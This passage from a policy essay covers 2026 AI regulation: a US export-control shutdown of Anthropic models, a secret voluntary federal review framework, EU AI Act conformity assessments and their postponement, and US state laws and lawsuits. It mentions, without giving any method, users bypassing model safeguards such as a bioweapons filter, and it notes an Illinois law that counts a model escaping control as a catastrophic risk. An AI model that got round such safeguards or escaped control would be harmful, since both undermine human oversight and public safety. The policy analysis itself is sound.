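The Commerce Department relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Its regulations also let it tell a company, in a private "is informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence because a foreign military intelligence service might get hold of the item. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has sent such letters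 fairly regularly about chip sales to China, but never one that covered every foreign national in the world.

The case for the department rests partly on the old "deemed export" rule. If an engineer in California shows controlled technical information to a foreign colleague, the law treats this as an export, even though nothing has left the country. Reddie explains that, by the same logic, letting a foreign national use a powerful model would be like sharing that information. The national security risk also comes from what a person can do with a model, wherever the computers are.

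However, a foreign user receives the model's answers, not the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought the bureau lacked that power. But the firm accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for fearing military use.

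In a June 18 letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law sets out for emerging technologies. They also asked whether officials had first given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and what the company had to do to regain permission (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later said there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one. The department had thus avoided procedural steps that would have slowed it down and might also have exposed weak evidence.

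Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to cancel the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its legal authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, without settling whether they had been legal.

### A veto without a procedure

The shutdown is weak evidence that procedural rules block safety improvements. No law required an impact assessment of Fable or Mythos, and Anthropic did not need anyone's approval to release them. The department blocked the models with an emergency order three days after their release. The order gave an official a veto as powerful as any in the NEPA cases, but with no standard of proof, no deadline and no stated way to satisfy that official.

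In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Martijn Rasser (2026) blames the damage on this lack of procedure. He argues that even if its technical case was sound, the government needed a trusted, standard way to check the claim and choose a proportionate remedy. Instead, officials had to decide whether to believe Amazon or Anthropic. He proposes that Congress create an AI security review agency with its own staff and money, new legal powers for emergencies, protection against political and industry influence, and a way to recognise allied countries' reviews. The agency would treat all developers alike and would not presume that a company's assurances were true.

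Anthropic also wants a law that would let the government block unsafe deployments. It said on June 12 that the statutory process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the order did not meet this standard. The company warned that if officials withdrew any developer's models over a narrow bypass, nearly all new releases would stop. It says every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses.

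The June events give some support to the view that a defined process would have done less damage. If the list of trusted partners that Lutnick approved on June 26 had been ready in advance, as it could have been, vetted US defenders need not have lost Mythos 5. A rule could also have required officials to compare the bypass with what weaker models can do before extending a halt beyond a few days. Anthropic is now drafting a scale for such comparisons with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a bypass on how much ability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to discover. Officials would need to check the scale themselves, because it would also be used to judge the companies drafting it.

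However, a permanent agency could cause more delay overall. Suppose developers release ten advanced models a year and the government shuts down one of them for 19 days. If a new agency had to approve every model first, and this added more than about two days to each release, the total delay would be greater than under the present system. An agency that acted only on evidence of a serious fault would avoid this problem, but it would miss dangers that only a review before release can catch, such as those in the 737 MAX.

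Rasser expects critics to say that either industry or the president would capture the agency. He replies that the existing arrangement is already open to capture, since one company's unverified claim about a competitor's product led to a worldwide shutdown. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rasser says an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his argument doesn't depend on it. A new agency would not remove that danger if the president could dismiss its leaders at will.

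### A voluntary review of up to 30 days

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, ten days before the shutdown. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order directed national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and then a framework for developers to ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. A developer could give the government access up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

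The government's next request came before that framework existed. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad release. Releasing a model in stages can be a sensible design choice, but OpenAI made this change at the government's request.

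Under the delay test, 12 or even 30 days is a short wait if the review can catch a model that would help attackers cause a disaster. Much of the review can take place while the developer finishes its own tests. But 30 days is how early the government may see a model, and an official who is still worried on the thirtieth day can ask for more time. OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse such a request two weeks after the action against Anthropic. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's process.

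Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, argues in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together let the president decide which models companies may release, when, and to whom. Dean Ball had reached a similar view from the other side of politics in his June post for the Foundation for American Innovation, and cited the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

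The description fits in one important respect, because developers now have good reason to wait for the government's agreement. But the system is still legally voluntary, and Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. A normal licensing system would also tell applicants what they had to prove and let them appeal. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks earlier and so hadn't prepared or hired the experts they needed.

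Conner would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Without these checks, a president could favour a company for political reasons. Conner also imagines the government giving one party's campaign early access to a new model and denying it to the other's.

### A framework kept secret

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not publish the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for the document's release. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the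 rules, while officials had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview.

There is a case for keeping part of the review process secret, because a published test of hacking ability could show attackers which abilities matter most, and developers could train their models to pass it. Those reasons don't justify hiding who must take part, how long a review may last or how a company can challenge the result. Huber's pesticide maker knew what the tests would cost, but a small developer that doesn't know these rules can't plan a release, and may hold back a security tool that officials would have cleared in a day.

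In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered, who had seen it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But in early November the White House's cyber office declined to hand over the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of December 2026, the White House is not known to have published the framework, so outsiders can't tell what a developer must show to release a model or how long officials may take to answer.

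## The EU AI Act: conformity checks and their exceptions

US officials withdrew and restored the two Anthropic models without a published procedure. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), by contrast, sets out in detail who must check an AI system, what they must check and who can stop its use. For most uses the Act lists as risky, the developer does the checking. In July 2026, the EU postponed the main checks to December 2027 and August 2028.

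### Which systems are high-risk

The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that, to count as high-risk, the AI must be such a product or a safety component of one. The product must also require an outside safety assessment.

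Article 6(2) covers uses listed in Annex III, whatever product they come in. The list has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the example of software that sorts job applicants' CVs.

Article 6(3) lets a developer decide that a system on the Act's high-risk list is not high-risk if the system only does something minor, such as putting documents in order for a person to read, and does not profile people. The developer must write down its reasons and register the system, but it doesn't need anyone's agreement.

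### Who does the checking

A conformity assessment is a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, which cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security. The developer, whom the Act calls the provider, must also run a quality management system.

In seven of the eight Annex III areas, the provider does the assessment itself under Article 43(2), and no official has to see it before launch. The provider's staff examine the technical documents and confirm that they built the system as described. The provider then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system, according to *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, a compliance guide.

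Providers of biometric AI are the exception. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, they may assess themselves only if they fully apply official technical standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the law for that product, which also requires a notified body for most medical AI. The Act therefore works like pre-approval for a diagnostic tool, but more like a documentation requirement for a hiring tool.

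Some organisations must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and any company that uses AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It covers only Annex III systems, excluding those used in critical infrastructure. The organisation must describe how long and how often it will use the system, whom the system could harm, and what staff will do if something goes wrong. It must send the results to a national authority, but doesn't have to wait for a reply.

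### Who can stop a deployment

| Who | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Before launch, for most medical AI and some biometric systems | Refuse a certificate |
| National market surveillance authority | Before a trial in real-world conditions | Refuse the trial plan |
| Judge or independent authority | Before police use live facial recognition in public places | Refuse permission |
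| National market surveillance authority, or the Commission's AI Office for some systems | After launch | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall |

The notified body's power could cause the most delay, because the Act sets no deadline for its decision. Police, by contrast, may start using the system without permission in urgent cases if they apply within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

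Anyone can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but the authority decides whether to act. Opponents can't use the Act to halt a launch by challenging the paperwork, as they could with NEPA for decades.

### Ways out of the normal procedure

Under Article 46, a national authority can let a provider launch a high-risk system in its country before the conformity assessment is finished. The permitted reasons, listed in activeMind.legal's *Article 46*, are public security, life and health, the environment, and key industrial or infrastructure assets. The permission lasts for a limited period, and the provider must complete the assessment without undue delay. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system first and request permission during or after use. The European Commission's *Recital 130* explains that getting new technology into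 use quickly may be crucial for people's health and safety.

This exception is narrow. Under Article 46(3), the authority can grant it only after concluding that the system meets the Act's requirements, so it must do a quick assessment of its own. Most Annex III providers assess their own systems, so they have no outside body to wait for. Makers of medical devices are likely to wait longest, but Article 46(7) allows them only the exemptions in medical-device law. That law lets a national authority authorise an unassessed device in the interest of public health.

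The exception for planned changes is more useful. A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A provider can therefore describe future retraining in the first assessment and release the retrained system without a new one, much as US developers can under FDA update plans. Article 43(4) states this explicitly only for systems that keep learning after launch, but the definition seems to cover planned updates to a fixed model too. Unplanned repairs also need no new assessment if they don't affect compliance. It is less clear whether a repair that makes a system much more accurate needs one, since accuracy is one of the requirements.

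Two exceptions work like categorical exclusions. Under Recital 55, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure, though a recital guides interpretation and isn't binding by itself. Annex III, point 5(b), makes credit scoring high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank can update its fraud detector as criminals change their methods without a conformity assessment. However, a detector that wrongly blocks innocent customers also avoids the assessment.

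The fraud exception doesn't cover public benefits. AI that a public authority uses to grant or reclaim benefits is high-risk under point 5(a). Dutch tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, relying partly on a risk-scoring system that used nationality as a factor.

Article 57 provides for regulatory sandboxes, which are programmes in which a developer tests a system under an authority's supervision. The developer can't be fined under the Act if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. It also receives a report that later assessors must take into account. A sandbox may therefore shorten the conformity assessment, but the developer still needs one before it sells the system.

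Developers can also run trials outside a sandbox under Article 60 for up to six months, and can extend them once by the same length. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the trial plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. The 2026 amendments opened these trials to AI in medical devices and several other regulated products.

### An intrusion detector at a water utility

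Suppose a water utility buys an AI tool that monitors its computer network and warns staff about intruders. The draft guidelines summarised in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* place an almost identical tool for electricity grids outside the high-risk rules because it serves only cybersecurity, alerts people and works independently of the equipment that runs the grid. The same reasoning should apply to water, so the utility can install the tool without a conformity assessment or a rights assessment, and may keep its old detector running or replace it immediately.

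Now suppose the vendor lets the tool close valves when it detects an attack. A false alarm could cut off a town's water, so the tool would no longer serve only cybersecurity. Under the new Article 6(1b), AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The tool would probably become high-risk, and once the duties apply, the vendor would have to assess and register it before launch. Stricter rules are sensible at this point because letting a system do more by itself can make it far more dangerous, as happened when Boeing expanded the powers of MCAS, the flight-control function on the 737 MAX.

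Other distinctions in the guidelines are harder to follow. A tool that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) adds that the rules apply only if the government has designated the utility a "critical entity". The same valve-closing tool could therefore need an assessment in a city but not in a small town whose utility has not been designated.

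### A retrained triage system

Suppose a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first, and the developer retrains it to miss fewer heart attacks. Annex III lists emergency triage, and such software is usually also a medical device. When both Annex III and the medical-device rules cover a system, the amended Article 43(3) requires the provider to follow the medical-device procedure, which would normally involve a notified body.

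If the developer planned the retraining in its first assessment, the AI Act requires no second one. But under medical-device law, the notified body may still have to approve an update that could affect safety or performance. If the developer didn't plan the retraining and it affects compliance, the new version needs a new AI Act assessment before it can be used. In the meantime, the hospital may use the old version unless an authority finds it unsafe. A public hospital must also write a rights assessment before it first uses the system, and update the assessment if the retraining makes it out of date.

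Article 111(2) exempts a triage system already on the market when the duties begin, until its design changes significantly. Because the system has never had an AI Act assessment, its developer has had no chance to set out planned changes in one. The first major retraining would make the whole Act apply, so the developer has a reason to leave the old model unchanged, just as owners of old coal plants avoided modifying them.

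### A fairer hiring tool

Suppose a company's CV-sorting tool wrongly rejects 12 percent of qualified women and 8 percent of qualified men, and a new tool wrongly rejects 8 percent of both. Until December 2, 2027, a vendor can sell the new tool without an AI Act assessment. After that, the vendor must assess it, sign a declaration of conformity and register the tool, but no outside body has to approve it. The employer must inform its workers' representatives and the applicants, and a public employer must also write a fundamental rights assessment.

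If the vendor's assessment takes four months and 1,000 qualified women apply each month, the old tool will reject 160 women whom the new one would have passed. But the assessment could reveal that the vendor measured fairness on applicants very different from the employer's. A further amendment, the new Article 4a, makes fairness testing easier by letting developers and employers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

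The employer may keep the old tool during the assessment and for years afterwards. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, also lets a vendor that lawfully sold even one copy before the duties began continue to sell the same model to new customers without an assessment, as long as the design stays unchanged. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final date, August 2, 2030. A private employer choosing between the tools in 2028 could therefore buy an old one that nobody had assessed under the Act, while the fairer one was still awaiting assessment. Huber criticised this kind of different treatment of old and new hazards in 1983.

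### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The omnibus of July 8, 2026 delayed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. It doesn't give a separate date for systems in both groups, such as the triage tool. It also gave countries another year, until August 2027, to open their sandboxes.

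The official reasons were late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

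A provider that follows these standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Without the standards, most Annex III providers can still assess themselves, but they have to work out what "accurate" or "robust" means for their system. Biometric providers lose the right to assess themselves, so late standards mean more work for notified bodies, which may also be in short supply.

The omnibus is meant to increase that supply. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, this power to assess AI lasts 18 months from July 27, 2026, so it would end about six months before the duties for these products begin. The binding text doesn't clearly set that end date, and the uncertainty matters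 to notified bodies planning their staffing.

### What a shortage of assessors did to medical devices

The EU's stricter Medical Device Regulation took full effect in May 2021, before there were enough assessors, known as notified bodies, to apply it. Legislators had good reason to tighten the old rules, since a French company had filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a notified body certified its quality system. Under the new regulation, notified bodies had to qualify again, and manufacturers had to replace their old certificates, originally by May 2024.

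Notified bodies received applications faster than they could issue certificates, and many old certificates were due to expire before manufacturers could replace them.

Manufacturers warned that they would withdraw some devices from the market, but they may have overstated the harm, because they wanted relief from the deadline and the EU extended it before many of them had to act. Some devices were probably old or unprofitable and would have disappeared anyway, and others may have lacked good evidence of safety. Even an exact count of withdrawn products wouldn't show whether patients lost a treatment that had no substitute. The backlog of applications is stronger evidence of a bottleneck than the warnings are of harm to patients.

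In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Manufacturers could use the extra time only if they did not significantly change a device's design or purpose. The extension kept useful products available but gave manufacturers a reason not to improve them.

The same thing could happen to medical AI, because notified bodies will be finishing the postponed device certificates at about the time the AI Act's product rules begin in August 2028. The hiring tool doesn't have to wait for a notified body, because its vendor does the assessment.

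### Whether the delay was wise

Companies had an interest in more time. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reports that banks were pleased with the delay, although from August they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. The best argument for delay is that companies would otherwise have paid for assessments based on guesswork and then repeated the work once the standards appeared.

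In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing the core duties and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some of them, such as those on transparency. By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" because they delayed the excessive requirements without removing them.

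The standards may not be ready by the new dates either. The Commission had proposed that the duties begin once standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Legislators made those the fixed start dates instead, which lets companies plan but means the duties could begin before the standards are finished.

The medical-device experience supports delaying the rules for systems that a notified body has to approve. It is much weaker evidence for delaying them for hiring tools and other systems that providers assess themselves. For these, the EU could have postponed only the duties that depend on standards and started the simpler ones on time, such as registration and telling applicants that AI is involved.

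The postponement also enlarges the group of exempt systems. A vendor now has 16 more months to launch a hiring tool without an assessment, and can then sell the tool indefinitely if its design doesn't change. Legislators could limit this by setting a final date for private users, like the one for public authorities. They could also let vendors make changes that reduce errors or bias before that date without losing the exemption.

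## US state AI laws: assessments, published frameworks and audits

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to require impact assessments for AI across many kinds of important decisions. The requirement was similar to the EU's checks on high-risk AI, which have been postponed, but Colorado repealed it in May 2026, before any company had to comply. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but don't let officials block a release.

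### Colorado's 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) aimed to prevent discrimination by AI that made, or was a substantial factor in, decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. A business that used such a system had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and write an impact assessment. It also had to tell people that it was using AI to make a decision about them, explain a refusal and offer an appeal.

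The assessment covered the system's purpose and data, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce that risk. The business kept the document, and the attorney general could demand a copy, but nobody had to approve it. The act did not specify whether the business had to finish its first assessment before launch. When a substantially modified version became available, the business had 90 days to write a new assessment, so an improved version could go into use before the assessment was done.

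Many improvements would not have needed a new assessment under Colorado's act. It defined a substantial modification as a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination, so a repair that only reduced bias did not count. The act also required yearly assessments of systems already in use. Huber's complaint that the law screens new hazards and ignores old ones therefore applies less to Colorado's act than to the EU's.

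The act exempted cybersecurity tools, firewalls, spam filters and anti-fraud software that didn't use facial recognition, unless they were a substantial factor in an important decision. A bank could update a tool that blocks suspicious logins without an assessment, but it needed one if it also used the tool's scores to refuse loans. Another provision protected steps to stop fraud or security incidents, but businesses had to prove that they qualified for it.

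The act also required less of small firms than its critics suggested. A business with fewer than 50 full-time employees did not need an assessment if it did not train the system on its own data, used it as the developer intended and passed on any assessment the developer had supplied. The dentist in Ball's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* could probably have automated the practice's forms under this exemption. The exemption fits the new pricing scheme less well, because the AI built it from the practice's patient records. One reader replied to Ball that it would be irresponsible to change a business that much without understanding the system.

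Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A company that found and fixed its own violation had a defence if it also followed a recognised risk management standard.

### Repeal before the start date

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but told legislators he was worried about its effect on the technology industry, according to CompliancePoint's *Colorado Enacts AI Consumer Protections*. The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024, later updated) reports that legislators moved the date to June 30 after businesses complained that the act was too complex to implement in time.

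Elon Musk's company x.AI challenged the act in federal court. The state's attorney general said he would not enforce it in summer 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). On April 27, 2026, the court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), so the lawsuit delayed the rule rather than an AI system.

Governor Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI act on May 14. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the replacement to wider worries about overregulation, also reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and in the EU's delay. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 act, called it "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

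The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the requirement for impact assessments. Developers must give their business customers instructions, known limitations and notice of important updates. Businesses must tell people when AI influences an important decision, explain a bad outcome within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The exemption for cybersecurity and fraud prevention no longer has its old condition, so a fraud tool that wrongly shuts out a customer probably escapes these duties.

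Colorado's new law applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that x.AI's lawsuit could delay it. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026). Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

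California still requires businesses to assess the privacy risks before they start using automated technology for important decisions about people, under California Privacy Protection Agency regulations in force since January 2026. A business has 45 days to update its assessment after a material change. The agency can demand to see the assessment but doesn't have to approve it.

### A lender replaces its credit model

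Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a Colorado lender each month, and the same number in each group would repay a loan. The lender's old credit model approves 600 men and 420 women. A new one approves 600 men and 540 women, so 120 fewer women get loans each month that its launch is delayed. *Obligations to assess* (Oduro, Moss and Metcalf, 2022) describes a common test for discrimination, the "four-fifths rule", which treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is below 80 percent of the comparison group's. The old model's ratio is 70 percent and the new one's is 90 percent, so only the old model is suspect under this rule.

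Under the 2024 act, the lender could have switched without a new assessment if the vendor had retrained the existing model and created no new risk of discrimination, but a model from a different vendor would have needed one. A cautious lender that spent two months on the assessment before switching would have refused 240 women whom the new model would have approved.

Under the 2026 act, the lender can switch immediately in either case. It must keep a record of its decisions and explain refusals, but the notice that federal credit law already requires can serve as the explanation if it contains the same information.

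However, the 2026 act doesn't require the lender to test the old model. The 2024 act required a yearly check and a report to the attorney general within 90 days if the lender found discrimination. If the lender finds the bias a year later because it didn't do that check, the old model refuses another 1,440 women. On these numbers, the assessment is worth a two-month delay if it gives the lender more than a one in six chance of finding the bias a year sooner. Oduro and colleagues similarly argue that assessments in general give developers a reason to revise a system, because they document harm before deployment.

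### Laws for the largest developers

The second kind of law covers "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The lender's credit model is far too small to be covered. Most of the duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one template.

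The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It counts only incidents in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments.

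| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

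The Illinois audit has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the act, including the duty to follow its own framework, but doesn't decide whether a model is safe enough to release. An unfavourable report doesn't stop a release. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

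### Whether a state can refuse a release

None of the three laws gives officials that power. In Illinois, a developer can publish its report when it releases the model, so no official has to read the report first.

Illinois's registration rule comes closest to a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The act gives officials no grounds for rejecting the statement, and a developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of that size. But the statement must contain "all the information required by the Agency", so officials could later ask for much more. New York has opened its own registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

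Environmental review became obstructive through a combination of features. The table compares the state laws with NEPA as it stood before December 2026:

| Law | Approval or study before action | Outsiders can sue under it | Courts can halt activity under it | New review after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEPA | Study | Yes | Yes | Yes, if substantial |
| Colorado, 2024 (never took effect) | Study, timing unclear | No | Yes, at the attorney general's request | Yes, but up to 90 days after release |
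| Colorado, 2026 | Neither | No | Yes, at the attorney general's request | No, only notice |
| California privacy rules | Study | No | Yes, at officials' request | Yes, within 45 days |
| California, SB 53 | Report, at release | Only employees, over retaliation | No, fines | Yes, at release |
| New York, RAISE Act | Report, at release | No | Apparently not, fines | Yes, at release |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Report, at release, and registration | No | No, fines | Yes, at release |

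The biggest difference from NEPA is that an opponent of an AI model has to persuade the attorney general to act, instead of suing directly as an opponent of a railway could.

The NEPA feature most common in the state laws is a new review after changes, which could delay a corrected safeguard. Illinois lets each large developer explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. A developer can therefore exclude small repairs, but it could also set the threshold so high that important changes don't need a report either.

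Legislators have considered stronger powers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the attorney general ask a court to enforce the ban. The original version of the RAISE Act, which the New York legislature passed in 2025, included a similar ban, but amendments removed it.

### How a document could become a veto

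A developer's own published framework can delay a safety fix. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to four weeks of testing before any change to the filter that blocks instructions for biological weapons. Users find a way around the filter, and engineers have a fix in two days. In Illinois, releasing the fix immediately would violate the framework and risk a $1 million penalty, while completing the tests would leave the filter vulnerable for four more weeks. The developer can avoid this by changing the framework and publishing the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. It could also include an emergency exception from the start. But its lawyers may prefer a vague framework with few commitments, which would be harder to violate and less useful to the public.

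Lawsuits under other laws are a second route. The Illinois act leaves existing legal remedies in place, so an injured person could cite a developer's safety report as evidence of negligence. Such a case normally ends in damages rather than a halt to deployment. The effect on the lender may be worse, because Colorado's 2026 act confirms that people can sue over discriminatory decisions influenced by AI, and a record showing that the old model was biased would help them. This gives the lender a reason not to measure the bias, or not to say why it wants a new model.

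The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill from February, would instead have used documents to protect developers. As introduced, it would have exempted a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harm, unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. That would make developers less afraid to write things down, but a weak protocol would give them the same protection as a good one.

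Insurers could block a deployment without any change in the law. Colorado's 2026 act stops lenders and vendors from using contracts to escape liability for their own discrimination, but lets them buy insurance. If an insurer covered a lender's old model but required an outside audit before covering the new one, and the lender couldn't risk going uninsured, it would have to wait for the audit before deploying the new model. This is a prediction, and some insurers may instead exclude AI altogether. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability coverage.

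Later amendments could add the missing powers. Illinois added an audit to the template less than a year after California adopted it, and from 2029 Illinois officials must report to legislators every year with any changes they recommend. A short amendment would be enough to require approval instead of publication. But legislators have also removed procedures. Colorado's repeal shows that a procedure can disappear quickly, though it is weak evidence against the claim that procedures are hard to remove, because no agency or company relied on this one yet.

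### The suit to stop frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

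California's Unfair Competition Law, which long predates modern AI, bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and judges can order a company to stop them. A private plaintiff can sue only if it has lost money or property because of the practice. This may be a serious obstacle for these groups, although the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes count staff time spent responding to the practice as such a loss.

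If the suit succeeded, it would halt far more than any of the state AI laws can, even if no required assessment or report were missing. Opponents could still bring such a suit if every AI statute were repealed. But the filing shows only that they can ask a court to order a halt, and judges may well decide that a question this large belongs to legislators.

The state AI laws could still make later suits easier. California courts have let private plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce some statutes that give them no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the state's Supreme Court allowed a claim based on a federal banking law that private plaintiffs could not enforce directly. A plaintiff might similarly argue that a developer's breach of its own framework under SB 53 was an unlawful practice. A judge could then order the developer to follow the framework, which might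 delay a release. It is uncertain whether SB 53 permits such suits, because only the attorney general can seek its penalties.

Using company leaders' warnings as evidence also gives companies a reason to write less frankly about a model's dangers, since opponents could quote their accounts when asking a court to stop its development. That would weaken the public record that Selbst values and that outside researchers use to find faults.

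### What compliance costs

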